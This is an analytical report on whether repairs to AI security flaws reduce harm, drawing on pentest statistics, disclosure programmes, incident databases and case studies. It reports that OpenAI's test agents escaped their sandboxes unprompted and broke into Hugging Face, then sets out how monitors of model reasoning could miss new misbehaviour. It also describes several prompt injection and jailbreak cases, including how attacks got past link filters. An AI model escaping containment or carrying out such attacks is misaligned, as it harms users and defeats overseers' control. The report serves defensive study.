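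GAO found serious gaps in all four products in the spring, but a single round of testing can't show whether they were improving. Officials at the companies generally said they would keep working on safety. GAO could check for improvement by repeating both scenarios on later versions with equally skilled investigators and recording exactly how long each attack takes. "Under 12 hours" is too vague to track progress, because it covers both an attack that takes 10 minutes and one that takes 11 hours.

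## What happens after a flaw is reported

Outside testers can find flaws in a system, but the risk falls only if somebody fixes them. Companies that pay experts to attack their AI applications leave most of the serious flaws unfixed.

### How many flaws get fixed

The best figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a customer's system and list the flaws they find. Cobalt anonymises the results and gives them to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws found in AI and LLM applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. Testers also rated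 32% of AI findings high-risk, compared with 12% of findings overall.

The Cyentia Institute also found that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. This isn't directly comparable with the 38%, which appears to pool all customers' AI findings. Suppose nine companies each fix nine of their ten flaws, and a tenth fixes none of its 100. The typical company fixes 90%, but the pooled rate is 43%. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) has a fairer comparison from that year's data, in which customers had fixed 21% of serious AI findings and 69% of serious findings of all kinds.

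The rise from 21% to 38% in a year is encouraging, though some of it may come from customers fixing old flaws, since the two reports cover overlapping periods. Different customers may also have bought AI tests in the second year.

When companies fix AI flaws, they do so about as quickly as they fix flaws in other software. High-risk AI flaws took 36 days to fix in the 2026 data, and Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics 2026 State of Pentesting Report* gives 39 days as the median organisation's time for high-risk flaws of all kinds. These times exclude unfixed flaws, so a company that fixes one easy flaw in a day and ignores nine hard ones has a repair time of one day.

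The AI figure had been only 19 days a year earlier, which Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* attributes to companies fixing only the easiest flaws. The later rise may therefore be good news. Suppose testers find 100 flaws, and in the first year customers fix the 21 easiest in an average of 19 days. In the second year they fix 21 equally easy flaws just as quickly, plus 17 harder ones that take an average of 57 days. The average rises to 36 days, although customers have fixed more flaws and nobody has become slower. The real figures may not be directly comparable, because Cobalt calls its repair time a mean in one publication and a median in another.

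The half-life of a set of flaws is the time customers take to fix half of them. It counts unfixed flaws as well as fixed ones, which makes it harder to misread. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life ranges from 10 days at the best organisations to 249 days at the slowest tenth. Customers have fixed 38% of the AI findings, so that group hasn't reached its half-life yet.

Cobalt's customers seem mostly to build applications on other companies' models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often OpenAI or Anthropic fixes reported jailbreaks. Cobalt also sells the tests it recommends, so it benefits if its figures alarm people. It claims in its blog post that two high-risk AI flaws stay open for every one that customers fix, but a fix rate of 38.4% means that 1.6 stay open for every one fixed.

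HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, gives less information about repairs. Bozdemir, in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reports that valid AI-related reports rose by 210% in a year, while the number of researchers working on AI doubled. Reports per researcher therefore rose by only about 55%, and much of the increase probably came from more people looking. Bozdemir describes a growing backlog of unfixed flaws but doesn't say what share of AI reports customers fixed. HackerOne sells an AI tool for sorting such reports, so it also has a financial interest in reporting a backlog.

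### Why reports stall

People who find a flaw in an AI system can't always agree on what they have found. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. They explain that when a prompt draws a harmful answer, testers often don't know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work too. Testers may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. By contrast, they can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is.

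The people who find a flaw often aren't the people who fix it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. A product team that doesn't know how often an attack works, or which variants exist, will struggle to decide how urgent the repair is and when it is finished.

Severity also depends on where a model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where the same weakness could do far more harm. Someone who reports a flaw in the model may know nothing about either product.

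Developers grade the reports they receive and have a reason to grade them low. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside tests, so accepting a report of a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Most developers don't publish their grading rules, and a flaw that one puts in its top category may be a low priority for another.

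Researchers may also have nowhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies handle jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programmes, which researchers must apply to join and which require a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

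Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks, and both want developers to treat such findings better. But their account of the programmes' rules is easy to check, and some of the obstacles would discourage anyone. Testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the usual legal protection for good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks. Developers also worry that a written record of a flaw could later help someone sue them for negligence.

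Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues partly support this reply, but they didn't include adaptive attackers. Stopping determined attackers may therefore take the long-term work Google describes, but Google could still be wrong to reject jailbreak reports.

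Non-disclosure agreements make sense before a jailbreak is fixed, because publishing it could help someone do serious harm. But Anthropic's bounty programme also forbids participants to discuss fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of reported jailbreaks these companies fix, or how long the fixes take, whereas Cobalt's data let them work out both for security flaws at ordinary companies.

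Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that assist hacking, is more open and lets anyone submit a report without signing an agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme pays nothing, and Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend the model.

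*From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 joint proposal by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, considers how to run programmes in which outsiders report ways to bypass AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that developers define clearly what counts as a successful attack, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how developers should fix reported weaknesses and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models.

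A report can also reach a company that can't fix the flaw. A bank might build a customer service assistant on another company's model. If a tester hijacks the assistant, the bank can't retrain the model, and the model's developer can't change what the bank lets it read. Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low repair rate for AI flaws largely to problems inside models, which customers' security staff often can't fix directly. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he recommends that they block the model's access to data instead of waiting for its developer to fix the problem.

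When one jailbreak works on several models, no developer can solve the problem alone. *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws to every affected company and arranged when to publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body for AI that would also grade reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix the flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it can help only if developers choose to respond.

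### Four flaws and their repairs

The table follows four flaws that became public. The first three are prompt injections and the last is a jailbreak.

| Product | Reported | First fix | Result of later testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 25 July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Incomplete on 28 July, apparently fixed on 13 August, found incomplete again after 20 August | Reported again |
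| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | A new attack got around the protection by 26 September | Second fix on 16 December 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | April 2025 | Further problems in May | Server-side fix in May, public disclosure on 11 June 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Already public for the previous model | None known | The old jailbreak still worked in May 2026 | Released copies can't be recalled |

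*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a flaw in Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant. Their team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet passed web pages to its model without separating them from the user's instructions. An attacker could hide instructions in a Reddit comment. If the user then asked for a summary of the page, the assistant could give the attacker what they needed to take over the user's Perplexity account.

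Perplexity responded within two days, but Brave found a day later that the fix was incomplete. Brave's last test before publication, on 13 August, suggested that the flaw was gone, but testing after publication showed that it was not. Without that later testing, the flaw would have appeared to be fixed in 19 days. Chaikin and Sahib don't say what Perplexity changed, so it is unclear which kind of fix failed.

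Brave disclosed another prompt injection flaw in Comet that October. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that the assistant read instructions in text too faint for people to notice. Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's post whether Perplexity had fixed this flaw.

Radware's two attacks on ChatGPT showed why retesting the original attack isn't enough. OpenAI released a fix for the first in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the report on 3 September. The fix restricted the altering of links, but the second attack later got around that restriction (Creative Collaboration, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, 2026).

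Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that Bugcrowd, which receives bounty reports for OpenAI, reproduced that second attack four days after the initial report. OpenAI's fix came 77 days later, so difficulty in reproducing the attack explains little of the delay. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that the new fix limited which links from emails the agent could open. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes another way for data to leak, through the part of ChatGPT that runs code.

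The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, became known as EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security startup Aim made Copilot leak internal data by sending an email, without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past a filter for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links, and a browser rule about which sites could supply images. It also stopped Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source.

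Microsoft took five months to deal with the Copilot flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss calling this "on the (very) high side". Gruss said Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the new kind of flaw to them. So even within one company, it can be hard to find the right people to fix a flaw. Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May.

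*EchoLeak* (2025) dates the final fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers. SecurityWeek reports that the company rated the flaw critical but told customers they didn't need to act. Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing. However, Ravia gives no retest results, so the public evidence that the fix worked is mostly Microsoft's own statement.

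In *Security Stress Test*, researchers at FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It took them about 15 minutes, and two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes. The new model refused every harmful request they made directly, so a test using only direct requests would have made it look safe. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The researchers conclude that any changes DeepSeek had made to its safeguards failed to address the old jailbreak. Their test doesn't show whether DeepSeek knew about the jailbreak or tried to stop it.

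### Removing a path or teaching the model to resist

A developer can respond to a prompt injection by training the model to ignore it, or by limiting the damage if the model follows it. Willison argues that stealing data through prompt injection requires three things: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the attacker controls everything the model writes.

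Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to plan for that worst case by assuming that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has seen. Training and input filters can make this less likely, but the researchers don't expect either to rule it out. The adaptive attacks on published defences, described earlier, support their view.

One of their cases shows the advantage of removing an attacker's path to a system. The red team found that an AI application for processing video used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The update fixed the known flaw, and the isolation should also stop an attacker from reaching those systems through an undiscovered flaw in the component. An engineer can check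 the isolation by examining the network settings, but nobody can examine a retrained model and confirm that it will resist the next malicious email.

Attackers got past the restrictions on links in ChatGPT and Copilot because those restrictions still allowed some outside connections. ChatGPT could still open addresses that an attacker supplied. Copilot's link filter missed another way of writing a link, and its browser rule allowed connections to some Microsoft services that would themselves contact outside sites. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using a connected account, such as the user's email, and then its stored memory in the same conversation, but Radware found that it could still use the memory first and then the account. Blocking all outside connections after the assistant has read a stranger's email would have stopped data from leaving by any of these links.

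That would also make the assistant less useful, since people sometimes want it to follow a link in an email. As a compromise, Chaikin and Sahib suggest that the browser ask the user to confirm any sensitive step, such as sending a message. This keeps the feature but relies on users reading each request before they approve it.

Developers can't stop some attacks by removing a path, because the harm comes through the model's answer. In a jailbreak, the harmful answer goes to the person who asked for it, and the developer can't block all answers without shutting down the product. The same is true when an injection corrupts the answer, as in the earlier example of hidden text that tells a recruiter's model to approve a candidate. For these attacks, developers have to rely mostly on training and filters, even though those defenses are easier to get around.

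Four cases are too few to show how often either kind of fix works. In three of them, more testing followed the first repair and showed it to be incomplete. Even if these three were a random sample, the true failure rate for first repairs could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

The sample is also far from random, because failed repairs are more newsworthy. Suppose researchers report 1,000 flaws and the first repair fails for 100 of them. If they publish half of the failures and 2% of the successes, readers will see 50 failures and 18 successes, a failure rate of about 74% when the true rate is 10%. The researchers may also have something to sell. Brave has a rival browser, and Aim and Radware offer protection against the kind of attack they describe. Radware (2026) announced its second attack with a statement that attackers were "already exploiting" the underlying blind spot, but gave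 no example. Non-disclosure agreements create a bias in the other direction by hiding some failed repairs.

For the same reasons, the cases can't show which company is best at fixing flaws. OpenAI's record includes an apparent failure followed by an apparent success partly because Radware retested its product. A product that nobody retests will have a cleaner record even if its fixes are no better.

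### Flaws that nobody can recall

In the first three cases, the company ran the product and could keep changing it until the attack stopped working. DeepSeek can do this only for the copies of its model that it runs itself. FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's online service, where DeepSeek could add a filter or switch to a safer version. But a downloaded copy can run without contacting DeepSeek, so DeepSeek can't update it, switch it off or find out that it exists.

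DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but the old one still works, and each owner decides whether to switch. For prompt injection, many owners will want to switch because they are at risk themselves. A company that runs an email assistant on an open-weight model has good reason to install a version that resists hijacking, as it would patch its other software. The company can also restrict the assistant's permissions without the developer's help.

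Patches for ordinary software work partly because the owner of a vulnerable machine usually wants to protect it. With jailbreaks, the person running a copy of the model may be the attacker, who benefits from the flaw. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the version that gives it, so a better version protects almost nobody from people who already have the old one.

Companies that offer open-weight models as a service could add their own filters, which would stop some casual misuse. They may not want to, because customers dislike refusals. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* promotes a later version of the model partly by reporting that it refused none of 840 security tasks in a benchmark built on real software flaws. The lack of refusals is an advantage for people doing legitimate security work, so a host with strict filters could lose customers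 to one without them.

Open weights also change when researchers should publish what they find. If a company runs the only copies of a model, a researcher can protect the public by staying silent until the company has fixed the flaw. For an open-weight model already in circulation, waiting doesn't lead to a full repair. FAR.AI tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community so that others can prepare. Attackers can read those warnings too, so a researcher still has to decide how much detail defenders need.

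## Incident and misuse records

Evidence that fixes reduce harm has to come from records of what goes wrong in real use. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues for judging cybersecurity in general by losses and disruption instead of the number of vulnerabilities found. For AI, the public evidence consists of incident databases, developers' reports of misuse, and searches of the web for prompt injections, and none of it yet shows that fixes have reduced harm.

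### What the records count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection built mostly from media reports. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the annual AI Index, as cited by RockCyber. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists another 148 that the database added from May to July 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, based on news stories.

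Most of these incidents have little to do with the flaws that developers find and fix. Of the 148, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and 19 under errors in court filings and other formal records. Only 11, or about 7%, fell under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one of those, someone reportedly used a disguised prompt to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

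OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose misuse they detect on their own services. These disclosures can cover cases that never reach the news, but they depend on how thoroughly the company monitors use. A developer that improves its monitoring may ban twice as many accounts even if misuse stays the same. The figures also omit anyone whose jailbreak evades monitoring, so they tend to miss the most successful misuse.

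Researchers can look for prompt injections directly, because attackers leave some of them on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for thousands of telltale phrases, then checked the matches. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses searched. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

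Many of these injections had purposes other than attacking users. About 4,000 tried to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 tried to identify AI visitors, while about 1,500 tried to manipulate someone's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. Rates were highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

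Google searched several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It reported only the percentage, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. Most of these injections looked like experiments or pranks, and Google saw few signs of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, and neither search covered private email, the route used to attack ChatGPT and Copilot in the cases described earlier.

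Google's finding concerns attempted attacks rather than harm. Attempts can rise while defences improve, as in the investment game, and can stay low for reasons unrelated to defences. Google thinks attackers had found these attacks difficult and AI systems too unreliable to be worth hijacking, and it expects both to change. If Google is right about the attackers, the small amount of harm so far is partly due to their lack of interest, so developers can't credit all of it to their fixes.

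### The missing denominator

Suppose people use an assistant a billion times in one year, and the databases record 100 incidents. The next year they use it four billion times, and the databases record 200. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 per billion uses to 50. If the incidents are equally serious, each use has become safer while total harm has grown. A user deciding whether to trust the assistant cares about the rate, and a government cares at least as much about the total.

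Even that conclusion requires the same share of incidents to reach the databases each year, and different shares could produce the same public record. If the share was 10% in both years, there were 1,000 incidents in the first year and 2,000 in the second. If it rose from 10% to 20%, there were 1,000 in both years, and the rate fell by three quarters. If it fell from 10% to 5%, there were 1,000 in the first year and 4,000 in the second, and the rate didn't fall.

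The share of AI incidents that gets recorded can change a lot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between an incident and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the database's maintainers have to pick up the report and judge it within scope. If half of incidents pass each of these six steps, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, so the count roughly triples even if the number of incidents stays the same.

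The number of incidents added also depends on what editors look for. The AIID added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, by Atherton's count, and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and searched for earlier ones. Others happened years before, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) adds that the database keeps revising its counts for past years.

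Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies' security. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Companies with very popular products and a lot of press coverage would probably have high counts however secure their systems were.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines AIID counts, company disclosures and notices under an EU law on online platforms into an index, and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. Better detection and duplicate notices probably inflate the index, so the true fall could be larger. But incidents may also attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The index also relies on estimates for some missing 2024 figures on banned accounts and has no such figures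 for 2023. Even if the fall is real, it might be due to people using AI for more routine tasks, and the index doesn't link it to particular fixes.

Rare disasters are a harder problem, because better reporting wouldn't help. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 2% a year, and a fix halves it. The chance of ten years without one rises from 82% to 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the fix worked, even though halving the risk might be worth more than everything else the developer does. For harms like this, the effort needed to break the safeguards is better evidence than the incident record.

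### Attackers who switch to another model

A developer's own records can show a large improvement even if the public gains little, because of displacement, where misuse moves to other models. Suppose 400 people a year use jailbreaks on one company's model to commit fraud, and a fix cuts this to 40. If 300 of the 360 people it stops succeed with a weaker model instead, the company sees a 90% fall in fraud, but the total across both models falls by only 60 cases, or 15%.

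Attackers who are banned from one service have many alternatives, because some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others and anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards. It is hard to tell how many switch, because a developer that bans someone can't see what they do on a rival's service. Studying this would require several developers to compare their records, which would still miss people who run a model on their own computers.

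Displacement is less of a concern for prompt injection. An attacker who hides instructions on a public web page attacks every assistant that reads it. If one company makes its assistant resist those instructions, its users are safer, and users of other assistants are in no more danger than before unless the attacker puts more effort into targeting them.

Strong safeguards on the most capable models can reduce harm from jailbreaks even if every attacker switches to a weaker model. The weaker model may give worse help, and an attacker who needs the best model's help to succeed will fail. This advantage shrinks as other models catch up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of the company's internal models.

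Others can prepare before weaker models catch up. If that takes a year and hospitals repair the flaws such a model could exploit in six months, the safeguards will have prevented attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the hospitals do nothing, the safeguards will mostly have delayed the attacks. A safeguard also gives no extra time when weaker models can already do what it blocks, as Anthropic found with the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. A developer who claims that a safeguard gives others time to prepare should therefore say which ability other models lack, how long they are likely to lack it, and who is using that time.

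### What research on ordinary cyber losses found

Simple comparisons between ordinary companies give the wrong answer about whether security measures reduce losses. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed studies of cyber risk and showed that simple statistics can link more security spending, or applying updates, to more break-ins. Companies that attract attackers have more reason to spend on defence, and many companies spend more after a break-in. When studies accounted for the threat each company faced and its exposure, indicators of better security did help explain which companies avoided harm.

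Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, show how to deal with the timing problem. From an official survey of Israeli firms, they analysed the 993 that knew about government security guidance issued in June 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers therefore used full implementation of the guidance as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects incidents only by changing how many precautions a firm takes. Firms that implemented the guidance had probably improved their defences before the period the survey asked about, which began no earlier than 2019.

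Firms that fully implemented the guidance had an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions, and 42% of them had to handle an incident. The other firms averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had to handle an incident. Dividing the 7-point difference by the 1.1 extra precautions suggests that each precaution lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 points. The full analysis, which also accounts for firm size, industry and online activity, gives a somewhat smaller effect. For large firms using cloud services, going from 13 to 18 precautions lowered the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six basic precautions lowered it from 80% to 42%.

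This is much better evidence than the raw comparison, but it relies heavily on that difference of 1.1 precautions. If firms that followed the guidance were also more careful in ways the survey didn't ask about, the method overstates the effect of the listed precautions. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with as incidents. Only about a tenth of firms with an incident said it had harmed them, so Gandal and colleagues couldn't study harm, even with some of the best data available.

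Insurers know more about losses, since a claim usually means somebody lost money. They also know how many policies they cover, so they can calculate a claim rate. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), for example, gives the number of claims per 100 policies. But the rate alone doesn't show why claims rise or fall. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) reports that both the frequency and the severity of claims hit record highs in 2025, which could mean weaker defences, busier attackers or both.

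*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) compares 18 studies, many of them from insurers. A smaller attack surface and faster patching were the most consistent predictors of fewer incidents. In data from the insurer Coalition, customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. This is some of the best real-world evidence for fixing known flaws, but both of the review's authors are affiliated with Coalition, and few of the studies could test causation.

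The amount of abuse can depend far more on exposure than on defences. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the number of internet addresses and domains a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An AI study that ignored how much people use each product could easily make popular products look less secure than they are.

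The review also shows that a security measure can perform much better in a narrow comparison than in a broad one. Microsoft researchers found that requiring a second proof of identity at login cut the risk of account takeover by 99%, but this measure had the smallest effect of the eleven that the insurance broker Marsh compared with claims. Companies may have applied it inconsistently, or attackers may have got in another way.

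Some of the apparent benefits probably come from companies being well run. After an attack, 69% of companies with that login protection paid a ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, although the protection does nothing to restore locked files. Marsh's parent company reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* (Recamara) that organisations that rehearse their response to a break-in were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one. Rehearsals may stop a small incident from growing, but organisations that hold them probably do many other things well.

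### The data an AI study would need

To tell whether fixes reduce harm, researchers would need to know how often people used each version of a product, what the product could access, and the date of every change to its safeguards. Counting uses isn't enough, because an agent that works for an hour with access to a bank account puts the account's owner at more risk than a question about cooking does. Researchers would also need the dates, causes and losses of incidents, some measure of how many people were attempting attacks, and a comparison group without the fix.

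New laws will supply some incident records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents, and that under a draft code of practice these reports would also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The reports should help researchers work out which flaw led to which harm. They won't cover uses in which nothing went wrong, so researchers would still need the total number of uses from developers to calculate how often incidents occur.

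For prompt injection, a developer could create a comparison group by releasing a fix to a random half of its users first. Suppose one user in 10,000 loses money to a hijacking each year, and the fix halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need to follow about 470,000 users in each group for a year, and would expect about 47 losses in the group without the fix and 24 in the group with it. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run this test in a few days if it learned of every loss, so it wouldn't have to withhold the fix for long. A bank with 5,000 customers using its assistant would have too few to run the test alone, but its insurer might be able to combine data from many such companies.

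This design doesn't work for jailbreaks. The victims are usually strangers whose losses never appear in the attacker's account records, and an attacker who gets the fixed version can switch to another model. Researchers would have to look for changes in fraud or hacking across society, where the effect of one developer's fix would be hard to detect.

### Repairs after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, AI agents, without being told to, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker was involved, but the case shows what a developer can publish about its repairs after a serious incident.

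On 5 July, before the break-in, OpenAI's security team began responding to an outage that the agents had caused. The team blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt the affected service. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. The team had fixed only the flaws it knew about, because it didn't yet understand that agents were communicating and escaping their restrictions.

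The changes after the break-in went much further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for test environments, tighter limits on network access, and automated monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and expanded training against the kinds of misbehaviour involved.

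The published evidence on effectiveness covers protections that OpenAI already had but hadn't used in the July tests, so it is of little use for judging the new isolation. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

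OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Testing the monitor on the July records is therefore close to retesting it with the original attack, and agents that misbehave in a new way may be harder to catch.

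Neither of OpenAI's August posts gives a success rate for attacks on the new isolation. A few months without another break-in would be weak evidence that the isolation works, because OpenAI also cut back the work that could have caused one. OpenAI could learn more by giving the same models the same difficult tasks in copies of the old and new environments, both cut off from real networks, and counting how often the models get out of each.

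## How to track an AI system's security over time

No one can yet tell from incident records whether fixes reduce harm, so a developer that wants to demonstrate progress has to attack each version of its system and compare the results. No single test is enough, because the developer needs to know whether old flaws have come back, whether its fixes stop variants of known attacks, how much effort a new attack takes, and how much the attackers have improved since the last round of testing.

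### Tests for every release

To catch regressions, the developer should keep every attack it has fixed and rerun them on each release, with the same number of attempts each time. This takes little effort, and if any attack succeeds, that is a reason to delay the release. The results can't measure progress, though, because the developer may have trained the system on these attacks.

To test whether fixes also stop variants of known attacks, someone outside the development team should hold a hidden set of attacks from the same families. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark secret. They also keep the details of the judge secret, because a developer could otherwise tune a system to satisfy the judge without making the system safer. A hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer that sees its score often enough can work out which changes raise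 it. The holder should therefore limit the number of runs and replace some attacks each round. The holder should also run the new attacks on the previous release to check whether they are harder than the old ones.

Neither set contains attacks designed for the new release, so the developer also needs adaptive attackers with a fixed budget of time, money and computing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends paying these attackers well for success and making sure they own no shares in the company. They should also have at least as much information as a real attacker would.

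The average time per successful attack should include the hours spent on searches that failed. Suppose ten people each get up to 40 hours to break a system. Five succeed after a total of 100 hours, and the other five use all their time and find nothing. Together they spent 300 hours, or 60 hours per success. Counting only the successful searches would give 20 hours and make the system look three times as easy to break.

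### Retesting an unchanged older system

Attackers also improve over time, so testers should attack the same older system in every round to separate the attackers' progress from the developer's. The developer therefore has to keep a complete copy of that system, including the filters, their settings and the surrounding software.

Suppose attackers needed 10 hours on average to break a system last year. With this year's tools, they need 4 hours to break the same system and 8 to break its replacement.

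| | Last year's attackers | This year's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| New system | – | 8 hours |

Without the retest, people would see only a fall from 10 hours to 8 and might conclude that the developer's changes had made the system weaker. In fact the new system takes the same attackers twice as long to break. But attackers now work 2.5 times as fast, so users are more exposed than they were last year:

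8/10 = (8/4) × (4/10).

The developer should report both facts because people need them for different decisions. The doubling shows that the changes were worth making and that anyone still using the old system should switch. The fall from 10 hours to 8 matters more to a company deciding whether to let the assistant make payments. If the developer published only the doubling, customers might think they were safer than last year, and if it published only the fall, managers might cancel work that had succeeded. The defence would have had to become 2.5 times as strong to keep users as safe as they were last year.

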